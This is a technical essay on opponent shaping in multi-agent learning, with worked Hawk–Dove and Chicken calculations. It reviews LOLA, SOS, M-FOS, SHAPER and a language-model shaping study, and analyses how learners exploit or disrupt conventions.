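A population of naive learners would move away from the states in the last three rows, because Dove earns more than the average there. The shapers stay in those states because each expects its own aggression to make the other retreat.

With an ownership cue and separate policies for the two roles, the shared level of aggression is still a rest point but is no longer stable, just as x = y = 1/2 was unstable for naive learners. When both sides use the same look-ahead rate and learn in small steps, the role that starts out more aggressive gets the prize, as it would between naive learners.

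Some owners that would otherwise lose to a LOLA intruder can keep the resource by using LOLA too. With η = 3, a LOLA intruder that starts at 40% Hawk can beat a naive owner that starts at 60%. If the owner also uses LOLA, the intruder's Hawk play rises only to about 43% before falling, and the owner keeps the resource. A settled convention is safer still, because one-step shaping barely affects it.

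On this calculation, mutual anticipation does the most harm before a convention has formed, or where agents have no cue on which to base one. But the calculation assumes small steps, and the published experiments on Chicken used larger ones, often with higher stakes.

### Hutter's games of Chicken

In Hutter's 2021 experiments, the agents are transparent to each other, and each can predict what the other will do against it. These predictions could go on forever, with A predicting B's prediction of A, so each agent must have at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of acting without predicting. A policy consists of four probabilities: that the agent predicts its opponent, that it swerves when it hasn't predicted, that it swerves after predicting that the opponent will swerve, and that it swerves after predicting that the opponent will go straight.

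The payoffs, with the row player's first, were these:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Straight | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

In each of 1,000 steps, the agents played a single round and then updated their policies. All four probabilities started close to one half, and the real learning rate was 1. Hutter repeated each pairing 100 times.

Two naive learners always ended with one going straight and the other swerving, for an average of 20 points each. Small differences at the start determined which one went straight. This is a convention between two individuals, and under it they average 10 points less each than if both swerved.

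Exact LOLA learners with different look-ahead rates did not share the prize so evenly. The table gives the average payoff to the learner on the left in the final round:

| Look-ahead rate | against 1 | against 3 | against 10 | against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A learner with η = 3 averages 33.0 against one with η = 1, which averages 9.8. More foresight than that hurts the learner, and at η = 10 it gets nothing against an opponent with η = 1. Hutter's explanation is that a very low rate adds nothing to naive learning, while a very high one relies on the opponent moving far along its current gradient.

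Hutter also ran these contests with SOS, a modified version of LOLA that Letcher and colleagues designed to prevent arrogance. When an SOS learner with η = 3 met one with η = 1, it stopped predicting its opponent and went straight, and the opponent gave way every time. Hutter compares this to a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in view of the other driver. The tactic depends on the opponent seeing the commitment, which transparency guarantees, whereas an ordinary intruder would have to show its commitment by fighting.

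When both learners used the same rate, the outcome depended on the version of the rule. At low rates, one swerved and the other did not, as with naive learners. At middling rates, mutual swerving became the most likely outcome for exact LOLA. But the averages on the table's diagonal run from 19.7 to 22.5, with error margins of about four points, so none is clearly better than the naive 20. Pairs of exact SOS learners never differed significantly from the naive pattern. Both rules produced more mutual swerving in a repeated version of the game, in which agents remembered the previous round instead of predicting each other.

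By contrast, with the first-order versions, which use the small-step approximation, LOLA pairs and SOS pairs ended with both agents going straight at high look-ahead rates. Each agent received −30, the worst outcome in the game.

SOS's crash is surprising, given its purpose. SOS checks its direction against a simpler rule called LookAhead, which keeps the naive and anticipating terms but drops the shaping term. Hutter observes that agents using LookAhead can themselves favour going straight, because they expect the other side to swerve. In the running example, with owner and intruder both at 60% Hawk, the LookAhead push is −0.2 + 0.023η, which turns positive once η exceeds about 8.7. Two agents can therefore drive each other into fights just by expecting each other to retreat, even if neither tries to shape the other.

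### Choosing which learner to send

Hutter treats the choice of learning rule as a game between the people who choose each agent's rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, a look-ahead rate of 3 is close to the best reply to every other rate, and two learners that use it earn 29.8 each out of the 30 available from mutual cooperation. In Chicken, 3 is again the best choice against every rate in the table, within the error margins, but two learners that use it earn 21.2 each, about as much as two naive learners.

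Foresight helps players cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Chicken, like an ownership contest, has two stable outcomes and each side prefers a different one, so foresight helps each side pursue the outcome it prefers.

The tandem game adds a reason to expect people to choose the more aggressive learning rule. Two SOS riders do better than two LOLA riders, but each rider does better with LOLA whatever the other chooses, so the choice of rule is a prisoner's dilemma. A LOLA rider exploits an SOS rider because, while s is between 1 and 1.31, the SOS rider always eases off and the LOLA rider always pushes harder, which keeps increasing the LOLA rider's advantage. Hutter expects people to choose LOLA here unless they can coordinate. If the same holds for ownership contests, neither owners nor intruders have much reason to send the learner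 that would spare them both a fight.

### When a crash costs a hundred

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) used a version of Chicken in which each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if they collide. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. This is the running example with the cost of a fight raised from 4 to 200 and 1 subtracted from every payoff.

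In their tournament, pairs of LOLA learners averaged −85.96, while pairs of naive learners averaged zero. The three outcomes other than a collision average zero across the pair, so the LOLA learners must have collided about 86% of the time. Lu and colleagues explain that from most random starting policies, a LOLA learner reaches a high probability of going straight in a single update. The result suggests that it then stays there whatever the other side does. A naive opponent gives way, and LOLA collects nearly the full prize, but another LOLA learner has made the same jump, so the two collide.

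Willi and colleagues used the same payoffs in the same year. First-order LOLA and SOS crashed in their experiments too, but exact LOLA swerved at high look-ahead rates. Chicken was the only one of their games in which the two versions of LOLA behaved differently.

A calculation from the payoffs suggests why. Suppose both drivers start with a 50% chance of going straight, and the look-ahead rate and learning rate are both 0.5. Each driver predicts that the other will retreat sharply, because going straight half the time against an opponent who does the same leads to such large losses. First-order LOLA extrapolates this retreat linearly and gives each driver a gradient of about +66. One step then makes going straight nearly certain. At that point the sigmoid function is almost flat, so even a loss of 100 per round barely moves the policy back. The exact gradient accounts for the fact that an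 opponent who is already certain to swerve can't swerve any more. It is only about +0.5, and the same step raises the probability of going straight to just 57%.

This explanation must be incomplete, because Lu and colleagues wrote their LOLA rule in the exact form and it still crashed. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear, but differences in starting policies or learning rates could account for it.

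### Repairing the rule

The proposed repairs change different parts of LOLA, and most were designed to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is no risk of a mutual crash.

Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) multiplies the shaping term by a number p between 0 and 1. It chooses p at every step so that the combined gradient never points against LookAhead's, and so that p shrinks towards zero as the naive gradient does. Letcher and colleagues proved that with small enough learning rates, SOS converges to stable rest points of naive learning when it starts near them, and that any point it converges to is a rest point. In the tandem game it reduced the average loss from 4/9 to zero, and in the iterated prisoner's dilemma it learned tit-for-tat as reliably as LOLA.

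These properties are useful for preserving an ownership convention. Once a convention has settled, both naive gradients are close to zero, so an SOS intruder has almost no shaping term to challenge it with. But the proof covers only small rates, and Hutter and Willi and colleagues observed the crashes at high rates.

COLA, or Consistent LOLA, corrects each learner's model of its opponent. It trains two neural networks, one per player, until each network's proposed step is the right one given the other's. This avoids the regress in which each learner assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, then that the opponent assumes the same of it, and so on. Willi and colleagues showed that this regress may not converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, the predicted steps roughly double with every added level of reasoning.

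Predicting the opponent's step correctly does not cure arrogance, so a false picture of the opponent cannot be its only cause. At a look-ahead rate of 1, one consistent pair of steps takes the tandem riders straight to s = 2, where each earns 2 less than it would if both were naive, even though each predicts the other's step perfectly. The timing mistake remains, because each side still treats the other's simultaneous step as something its own step can change. Letcher and colleagues had shown that removing this dependence makes the rest points safe again, but it also removes the ability to shape the opponent.

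On Chicken, COLA swerved at high look-ahead rates. Shaping may explain little of this, since Competitive Gradient Descent, which has no shaping term, swerved too. At look-ahead rates between 0.05 and 0.1, COLA's networks also had trouble finding steps consistent with each other.

POLA, or Proximal LOLA, is designed to make LOLA less sensitive to how a policy is parameterised. Zhao and colleagues penalise each update according to how much it changes the policy's behaviour, regardless of how far the parameters move. This should prevent the leap from 50% to near certainty in the calculation above. But a POLA learner still assumes that its opponent pursues its own payoff without trying to shape anyone, which is false when both players are POLA learners.

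In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) drop the predicted learning step. They assume instead that the opponent estimates the long-run value of each action and favours actions with higher values. The shaper changes its own behaviour to change those values, which it can estimate from the opponent's actions and rewards without access to the opponent's parameters. They tested LOQA on the iterated prisoner's dilemma and on the coin-collecting game that Foerster and colleagues had used to test LOLA. In the coin game, training took about two hours, compared with eight for POLA. Both games reward reciprocity, and neither test shows what happens when each side waits for the other to yield.

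Advantage Alignment (Duque et al., 2025) in effect builds reciprocity into the learning rule. It makes actions that benefit the opponent more likely when past play has gone well for the shaper, and less likely when past play has gone badly.

### A deeper reasoner meets a shaper

The Chicken results so far date from 2021 and 2022. A more recent test appears in the revised version of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019), which acknowledges a 2026 grant and covers methods published up to 2025. Its agents play repeated Chicken, in which each gets 0 if both swerve and −4 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets −2 and the other gets 1.

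Their agents reason to different depths. A level-0 agent ignores its opponent. A level-1 agent tracks how often the opponent has chosen each action and responds accordingly. A level-2 agent assumes it faces a level-1 agent and predicts what that opponent will learn. This is also a kind of foresight, but it relies on a running model of the opponent's values and needs no gradients.

Against WoLF-PHC, an older rule that learns faster when it is losing, the extra depth helped. The level-1 agent ended up swerving while WoLF-PHC went straight, and the level-2 agent reversed the outcome.

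A simplified version of LOQA committed to going straight. The level-0 and level-1 agents gave way, which is the outcome opponent shaping aims for. The level-2 agent expected LOQA to give way instead, and because LOQA never did, the two kept colliding, at −4 each. Gallego and colleagues saw the same pattern with POLA as the opponent. They did not run Advantage Alignment, so its behaviour in this kind of contest remains an open question.

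This clash is more informative than another case of LOLA playing a copy of itself because the two sides used different methods. Each side modeled the other as adapting and yielding, and that was enough to produce the deadlock. LOQA and POLA fix several of LOLA's technical faults, but not this one.

One agent did avoid the crash. It kept several models of its opponent and counted how often each had correctly predicted the opponent's moves. Against LOQA, it concluded that its opponent would never swerve, so it gave way and received −2, the best payoff available against such an opponent. An owner that learned this way would not fight a determined intruder for long, but it would also give up the prize to any intruder that could keep attacking long enough to convince the owner it would never back down.

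## Planning over many of the opponent's learning steps

An intruder that fights a settled owner once loses a contest and barely changes the owner's policy. If it fights thirty times in a row, it loses far more, but by then the owner may have learned to give way, in which case the intruder wins every later contest. LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, which is too short to evaluate such a plan, and looking further ahead by the same method is impractical. The Cooperative AI Foundation's explanatory article *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes differentiating through several learning steps as unstable and intractable.

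Later shapers avoid the problem by dropping the derivatives. Their designers treat the opponent's whole course of learning as a game and use an ordinary learning algorithm to train the shaper to play it well. A shaper trained this way, on its total reward over many of the opponent's learning steps, is a long-horizon shaper.

### A game whose moves are policies

Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS, which Lu and colleagues introduced, places one game inside another. The inner game is the ordinary one, such as Chicken. The outer game has three parts:

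- its state is the pair of policies that the two players used in the last episode of the inner game;
- the shaper's move is the policy it will use in the next episode;
- its reward is the shaper's return from that whole episode.

Between the shaper's moves, the opponent updates its policy by its own rule. The shaper treats this update as part of the outer game's response to its moves, much as a chess program treats the other side's replies. In the running example, the state is the pair of Hawk probabilities x and y. The intruder picks a new x, collects 1 + x − y − 2xy, and then sees the owner's new y.

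Training goes like this:

1. Give both players fresh random policies.
2. Play an episode and record the shaper's return.
3. Let the opponent update by its own rule. Meanwhile a neural network reads the two old policies and produces the shaper's next one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a hundred times and add up the returns.
5. Adjust the network so that the total rises, and start again with a new opponent.

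For the last step, Lu and colleagues used two general-purpose methods, PPO (a standard policy-gradient algorithm) and a genetic algorithm, which makes random variations of the network and keeps those that score best. Neither method requires an explanation of why a sequence of moves led to high returns. If early fighting tends to precede high returns, training makes it more likely.

M-FOS therefore needs no model of the opponent's learning rule, but in matrix games such as Chicken, its network does need the opponent's exact policy after every episode. It also needs a great deal of practice against opponents that learn in the same way as the one it will eventually meet. When *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* retrained M-FOS for a 2026 tournament, training used 1,024 updates of the network, each based on 4,096 runs of 100 steps, for a total of more than four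 million opponents. The Cooperative AI Foundation article raises the problem of training such a shaper where the practice itself is dangerous, as in driving. An intruder has a similar difficulty. It can't start over with the same owner, so it would have to learn from many owners or from simulated ones.

The benefit of a longer horizon is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs Foerster and colleagues used, where mutual cooperation gives −1 per round, LOLA averaged −1.30 against a naive learner and M-FOS averaged −0.51. The naive learner averaged −2.14 against M-FOS, although it could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between outright defection and a policy that rewarded cooperation just enough to sustain it. The naive learner's policy always lagged behind these switches because one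 gradient step did not take it all the way to its best reply. LOLA had an exact model of the naive learner's update rule but did not find this strategy, a failure Lu and colleagues attribute to its short horizon.

### One network with a longer memory

In larger games, a policy has too many parameters for one network to output another's in full, so M-FOS uses two networks, one that plays and one that processes each episode and sends the player a signal about how to behave in the next. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, showed that a single network can do both jobs. Their shaper, SHAPER, is a recurrent network, meaning that it carries a memory from each step to the next. It keeps this memory between episodes and clears it only when it moves on to a new opponent. Its weights change only between opponents, so everything it learns about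 a particular opponent has to go into the memory.

Khan and colleagues argue that such a memory must hold both *history* and *context*. History is what has happened in the current episode, which a player needs in order to retaliate. Context is how the opponent's behaviour has changed from one episode to the next. An intruder would use history to respond to an owner that has just fought, and context to notice that the owner now fights less than it did twenty contests ago.

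One experiment tested the value of context by stopping the opponent's learning after two episodes of the prisoner's dilemma, without telling the shaper. SHAPER averaged −0.8 per step, compared with −1.25 for a version without context. With context, SHAPER stopped trying to influence the opponent once it no longer learned, and exploited its fixed policy instead. It defected whether that policy was to cooperate or to defect. An intruder with this ability could break off a challenge to an owner that would never yield, instead of continuing to take losses in fights from which the owner learned nothing.

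Khan and colleagues also found that a shaper can appear to succeed without shaping its opponent. In the coin-collecting game, trained shapers picked up all the coins before their inexperienced opponents could reach them, so the opponents had nothing to learn from. The researchers recommend checking that a beginner can still learn when it plays against a skilled opponent that isn't a shaper. The same check would be useful in any contest between a practised intruder and an untrained owner.

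### M-FOS in Chicken

In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, winning brings only 1 and a collision costs each driver 100. Each run lasted 100 learning steps from random starting policies. M-FOS produced these average payoffs:

| M-FOS plays against | M-FOS | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| LOLA, when M-FOS also learns its opening policy | 0.5 | −1.5 |
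| Another M-FOS learner | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Against the naive learner, M-FOS took nearly the whole prize and rarely fought. The pair's total averaged −0.06, and only collisions bring it below zero, so they collided in about three of every 10,000 rounds.

Planning a hundred steps ahead was of little use here. LOLA, which looks only one step ahead, averaged 0.94 against the same opponent. At the learning rate of 1 that Lu and colleagues used, a naive driver facing an opponent that goes straight half the time retreats almost completely in a single learning step, which leaves little for a shaper to gain over later steps.

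M-FOS lost to LOLA because LOLA committed to going straight first. M-FOS had to play its first episode with a randomly drawn policy, and by the time it could choose its own, swerving was its best option. When it could also choose its opening policy, it came out ahead with 0.5, but the pair now lost a combined 1.0 per round, or about one collision in every 200 rounds. The learner that committed first had the advantage, so a long horizon helped only a learner that could also choose its opening policy.

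Pairs of M-FOS learners avoided collisions after Lu and colleagues trained each learner first against only naive learners, then gradually replaced these with another M-FOS learner. The score of −0.01 doesn't show what the pair settled on. Two drivers average zero whether they both swerve or have settled which of them goes straight, and only the second arrangement resembles an ownership convention.

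### The same shapers without that schedule

The Cooperative AI Foundation article left open whether two M-FOS agents might converge on a bad outcome. In Chicken they can. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* entered M-FOS and SHAPER in a tournament after training both only against naive learners. Two drivers who swerve get 3 each, a driver who goes straight past a swerving one gets 4 and leaves 1, and a collision gives both 0. These were some of the average payoffs per round to the player on the left:

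| | against naive learner | against M-FOS | against SHAPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 3.91 | – | 0.06 |
| SHAPER | 3.92 | 0.26 | – |
| Naive learner | – | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Both shapers took almost all of the payoff when they played the naive learner. Given M-FOS's score when they played each other, they must have collided in at least 94% of rounds, because every other outcome would have given M-FOS at least 1. When each entrant played a copy of itself, the two shapers had the lowest scores.

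Over the whole tournament, the naive learner came second of seven and M-FOS came last. A naive learner gives way to an aggressive opponent and keeps its 1 point, while two shapers that have practised only on naive learners each wait for the other to yield. M-FOS's average also depended heavily on the other entrants, falling from 1.60 to 1.34 after SHAPER joined.

Unlike the M-FOS agent in the 2022 self-play result, the tournament's agent had never practised against another shaper. Together, the two results suggest that whether shapers fight depends on what they practised against as well as on having a long horizon.

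### A language model that shapes another

In 2025, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tested whether language models can do the same, using ShapeLLM, an adaptation of M-FOS and SHAPER. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. The prompt described the payoffs and the previous round, and each player chose its move by answering with a single token. If both drivers swerved, each got 2. If only one went straight, that driver got 3 and the other got 1. If they collided, each lost 5.

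The players met in trials of five episodes, each 20 rounds long. The naive learner updated its weights after every episode to increase its return from that episode. The shaper updated only at the end of the trial, to increase its total return over all five. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of each outcome in the trial. This count carried over between episodes, which gave the shaper what Khan and colleagues call context. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds.

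Two naive learners averaged 2.00 each over ten runs with different random seeds. Every run settled on one player going straight and the other swerving, and the two players won about equally often. They would have earned the same average if both had always swerved. When one player was a shaper, it won in all five runs, averaging 2.98 while its opponent averaged 1.01. Early in training, the shaper sharply reduced how often it swerved, and its opponent adapted.

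Further runs varied the opponent's initial aggression by changing the labels for the two moves, which shifted the untrained model's inclinations. Opponents began by swerving about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, and the shaper averaged 3.00, 2.99 and 2.95 against them, respectively. The last result is the most relevant to ownership, because even the opponent that usually went straight at the start ended up yielding.

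The shaper also had more information than its opponent, so a control experiment gave a naive learner similar counts, reset after each episode. With the original labels, this player averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but the pair happened to start with that player often going straight and the other swerving. With labels that reversed this starting tendency, the better-informed naive learner averaged 1.00 and its opponent 3.00 in every run. With the same reversed labels, a shaper got almost the maximum payoff. The starting tendency decided which of two naive learners won, but training over whole trials let the shaper overcome it.

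The control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the shaper won because it learned more slowly. In the main Chicken runs, the shaper's learning rate was a tenth of its opponent's. When both drivers start out too aggressive, both have reason to back away. The slower learner is still going straight when the other begins to swerve, so it can win without any foresight. Both players in the control learned at the ordinary rate, so the experiment did not separate the effect of planning from that of learning slowly. A naive learner with the shaper's learning rate would be a useful comparison.

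It is also unclear how far the result extends, because the experiment used one small model, which could not reason before choosing or talk to its opponent. Each shaper faced the opponent it had trained with, whereas Lu and colleagues and Khan and colleagues tested their shapers on newly initialised opponents. Each trial contained only five episodes, so the shaper planned over a handful of the opponent's updates. In practice, a language-model agent that keeps learning from its interactions might give a shaper many more updates to plan over.

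### What it costs to break an owner's habit

The opponents in these experiments did not start from a settled convention. M-FOS played learners that started with random policies, and the most aggressive of ShapeLLM's opponents began by going straight about 75% of the time. We can use the running example to estimate how much payoff a challenger would lose by challenging a more settled owner. The figures below come from a continuous-time calculation on that example, with V = 2 and C = 4, not from any of the papers.

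Suppose the intruder always plays Hawk (x = 1). The owner initially plays Hawk 95% of the time and uses gradient learning to update a sigmoid policy, with a learning rate α of 1 per contest. If we treat its learning as continuous, the calculation has four steps.

When the intruder always plays Hawk (x = 1), its payoff of 1 + x − y − 2xy simplifies to 2 − 3y. It loses 0.85 per contest at first and starts to gain once the owner plays Hawk less than two-thirds of the time.

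**The owner's learning.** Against an intruder that always fights, the owner's incentive to play Hawk is 1 − 2x = −1. Its parameter b, which is the logarithm of its odds of playing Hawk, therefore falls at the rate

db/dt = −α · y(1 − y)

The owner starts at 95% Hawk, or odds of 19 to 1, so b starts at ln 19, about 2.94. The change is slowest at first because y(1 − y) is only 0.0475 at that point.

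**The time needed.** Inverting this rate and adding up the time over each small change in b gives the time taken to reach any later value:

t = [T(2.94) − T(b)]/α, where T(b) = 2b + e^b − e^−b

T starts at 24.8 and falls to 2.9 when the probability of Hawk reaches two-thirds (b = ln 2). The intruder therefore takes a loss for 24.8 − 2.9, or about 22, contests.

**The running total.** Adding up the intruder's payoffs over the same path gives its total so far:

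[G(b) − G(2.94)]/α, where G(b) = e^b − b + 2e^−b

G is 16.2 at the start and 2.3 at two-thirds Hawk, so the intruder is down about 13.9 units when its losses stop. The total returns to zero when G is back at 16.2, just before contest 36. At that point b = −1.95 and the owner plays Hawk about 12% of the time.

| Contests so far | Owner plays Hawk | Intruder's payoff per contest | Intruder's total |
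|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | −0.85 | 0 |
| 10 | 91% | −0.73 | −8.0 |
| 20 | 75% | −0.25 | −13.6 |
| 22 | 67% | 0 | −13.9 |
| 30 | 24% | 1.28 | −8.4 |
| 36 | 12% | 1.64 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.85 | 25 |
| 100 | 1.5% | 1.96 | 122 |

An intruder that yielded throughout the same 100 contests would collect about 2 units, from the few occasions when the owner played Dove.

Whether the challenge is worthwhile depends on how much the intruder values later contests. Suppose it multiplies the value of each successive contest by a discount factor, which can also represent the chance that the two players meet again. The early losses and later gains balance when this factor is about 0.951. If the intruder also counts the small amount it would have gained by yielding, the break-even factor rises to about 0.953. A chance of about 0.95 corresponds to an average of about 20 contests, fewer than the 36 needed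 to recover the loss. The challenge can still be worthwhile because some runs last much longer than average, and the intruder wins nearly all the later contests in those runs.

An intruder needs foresight only for the first 25 contests, after which even a naive one would go on fighting. If it stops before then, it does not recover its early losses. An intruder that gives up after 20 contests is 13.6 units down, and the owner, still playing Hawk 75% of the time, returns to its old habit as soon as nobody challenges it.

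Challenging only some of the time is also less efficient for the intruder. While the owner still nearly always fights, an intruder that plays Hawk three times in four loses about three-quarters as much per contest as one that always plays Hawk, but it weakens the owner's habit of fighting only half as fast. It therefore loses about one and a half times as much in total to weaken the habit by the same amount. If the intruder plays Hawk less than half the time, the owner's habit doesn't weaken at all.

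The owner also loses out. Over the 22 contests in which the intruder's payoff is negative, the two players together earn about 77 units less than they would have under the settled convention. Once the reversed convention replaces it, they again earn a total of 2 units per contest, and the only lasting change is which player gets them.

### How the price changes

These results depend on the owner's learning rate. If the owner learns at a tenth of the rate, it takes ten times as long to change and the intruder loses ten times as much. The intruder then loses for about 220 contests, ends up 139 units down and recovers the loss at about contest 356. The required discount factor rises from 0.951 to 0.951^0.1, or 0.995. If the owner learns twice as fast, it gives way in half the time, and a discount factor of 0.90 is enough.

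The strength of the owner's habit matters just as much. At a learning rate of 1:

| Owner starts at | Contests at a loss | Largest total loss | Loss recovered by contest | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% Hawk | 10 | 4.7 | 18 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 22 | 13.9 | 36 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 105 | 92 | 161 | 0.99 |

Both the time and the loss grow roughly in proportion to the owner's odds of playing Hawk, which are 9 to 1 in the first row and 99 to 1 in the last. At this learning rate, the required discount factor happens to be close to the owner's starting probability of playing Hawk.

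Doubling C to 8 protects the owner less than one might expect, because it makes each fight more harmful to the intruder but also gives the owner a stronger reason to retreat. The losing period falls from 22 contests to about 9, and the largest loss rises only from 14 units to about 18.

The owner's learning rule can matter more than any of this. An owner at 95% that learns by the replicator dynamic, as under Hennes and colleagues' rule, gives way after two or three contests, and the intruder loses only one to two units. Most of the intruder's loss in challenging a settled owner comes from how slowly the ordinary policy-gradient rule learns.

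These figures are for an owner that learns from its exact expected payoff. A real owner would learn from the outcomes of individual contests, so the time it took to give way would vary from one challenge to the next. The intruder also has to keep meeting the same owner, as in the one-step calculation.

### Why a single step misses the opportunity

A learner that anticipates only one step weighs the first fight's immediate loss against its effect on the next contest. When the owner plays Hawk with 95% probability, fighting instead of yielding lowers the intruder's payoff by 0.90. The fight reduces the owner's probability of playing Hawk to about 94.8%, which raises the intruder's payoff by 0.007 if it fights again in the next contest, so the loss is more than a hundred times the gain.

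This is why the original LOLA rule would need a look-ahead rate of about 200 before a peaceful intruder challenged this owner. The long-horizon calculation uses the same owner, payoffs and learning rule, but it gives a different answer because the effects of the fights accumulate. Each fight leaves the owner a little less settled, which makes it learn faster, and the intruder goes on collecting the prize long after the fighting has stopped.

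A learner with a long enough horizon can therefore gain by attacking a settled convention, even though one-step anticipation barely affects it. The horizon also determines which conventions are at risk. In runs of 100 contests, like the 100 learning steps on which Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS, an intruder would gain 122 units by attacking the owner at 95%. Attacking the owner at 99% would leave the intruder about 91 units down at the end, so a shaper trained on such runs should learn to leave that owner alone. In runs of several hundred contests, it should learn to attack both.

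## How much each kind of learner can be made to lose

An intruder that keeps fighting a settled owner gains overall if the two meet often enough. How often they must meet depends on how the owner learns, and the figures so far cover only a few learning rules. Economists and computer scientists have also studied how much a player can win from any learner that meets a stated standard of performance, whatever rule it uses. Their results are long-run averages that leave out most of the player's early losses, but each result holds for a whole class of learners.

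### The value of committing first

The benchmark in this work is the Stackelberg value, the most a player can get by committing to a strategy first when the other player plays its best reply. In the running example, suppose the shaper commits to playing Hawk with probability h. If h is above one half, the learner does better playing Dove, and the shaper earns 1 + h. If h is below one half, the learner plays Hawk, and the shaper gets −h. The shaper's best commitment is to always play Hawk, so the Stackelberg value is 2.

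The value is the same for an owner and an intruder, because the payoffs ignore who came first. But the two roles start from different places under the ownership convention:

| Shaper's role | Shaper: convention → committed to Hawk | Learner: convention → facing that commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Always the owner | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Always the intruder | 0 → 2 | 2 → 0 |
| Each role half the time | 1 → 2 | 1 → 0 |

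A shaper gains from commitment only in contests where it is the intruder, because the convention already has others yield to it when it is the owner. If others yield to it in both roles, it earns 2 per contest, twice what it earns under the convention.

### Three standards for a learner

A learner's regret is what the best single action would have earned, if repeated throughout against the same opponent moves, minus what the learner actually earned. Suppose the opponent plays Hawk in 60 of 100 contests and Dove in the rest. Always playing Dove would have earned 40, and always playing Hawk would have earned 20. A learner that tossed a coin each time would earn 30 on average, so its expected regret is 10, or 0.1 per contest. A no-regret learner's regret per contest shrinks towards zero as the number of contests grows. The coin-tosser is not a no-regret learner, because its regret stays at about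 0.1 per contest if the opponent keeps playing Hawk 60% of the time.

A mean-based learner nearly always plays whichever action would have earned clearly more so far. In the running example, Dove would have earned one unit more than Hawk each time the opponent played Hawk, and one unit less each time the opponent played Dove. So the learner plays Hawk if the opponent has played Dove more often than Hawk, and otherwise plays Dove. After the opponent has played Hawk 100 times in a row, the learner would keep playing Dove for roughly the next 100 contests, even if the opponent played only Dove in them. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, whose continuous-time version is the replicator dynamic.

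The sigmoid owner from the long-horizon calculation also belongs here, provided it learns in small steps. In each contest, T(b) changes by the learning rate times Hawk's advantage over Dove, so the owner's policy depends only on its starting point and the difference between the two actions' total payoffs.

A no-swap-regret learner meets a stricter standard, which is that it could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. Suppose a learner played Hawk 50 times and its opponent also played Hawk in 40 of those contests. The learner earned −20 in total but would have earned 10 by playing Dove in the same contests, so its swap regret is at least 30.

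With only two actions, every no-regret learner also meets the stricter standard. Replacing every Hawk with Dove is the same as always playing Dove, and the reverse replacement is the same as always playing Hawk. Making both replacements at once gains the sum of the two separate gains. The two standards differ only when the learner has three or more actions.

### What a shaper can secure, and what it cannot exceed

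Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a shaper can earn arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. The proof assumes the learner has no action that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats. The shaper commits to its Stackelberg strategy, adjusted slightly if needed so that the desired reply is strictly the best one. Every other reply then earns the learner less by at least a fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose those replies in only a vanishing share of rounds.

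In Hawk–Dove the shaper needs no adjustment. Each time the learner plays Hawk against a committed Hawk, it lowers its own payoff by 1 and the shaper's by 3, so the shaper falls short of its Stackelberg value by three times the learner's regret. The sigmoid owner that started at 95% Hawk, with a learning rate of 1, accumulates a regret of about 26 over 100 contests, so the intruder averages 1.22 per contest. Over 1,000 contests the regret grows only to about 29, and the intruder averages 1.91.

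Deng and colleagues also proved upper limits. A shaper cannot average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner has no swap regret. In the rounds where the learner took a given action, that action must be close to a best reply to the shaper's average behaviour in those rounds, or the learner could have gained by swapping it for another. The Stackelberg value is by definition the most the shaper can earn when the learner plays a best reply, so the shaper cannot beat it in any such set of rounds. The same limit applies to every no-regret learner with two actions, since it has no swap regret either, and to every no-regret learner in a constant-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

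With three actions, a shaper can earn more than its Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. Deng and colleagues showed this with the following game. The shaper chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first. Here ε is a small positive number.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, ε | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The shaper wants the learner to choose Right while the shaper plays Bottom. But if the shaper commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives the shaper more than 0 on average, so its Stackelberg value is 0.

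The shaper does better by switching actions halfway through the game. It plays Top for the first half, and the learner settles on Left. Then it plays Bottom. Left soon loses its small lead, but Mid's losses from the first half leave Right with the highest total payoff until almost the end, so the learner switches to Right. The shaper earns about 0 per round in the first half and 2 in the second, for an average of 1. The learner has almost no ordinary regret, because no single action would have done noticeably better over the whole game. Its swap regret is large, because Mid would have earned 1 more than Right in nearly every round in which the learner chose Right.

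### Why the limits do not save the owner

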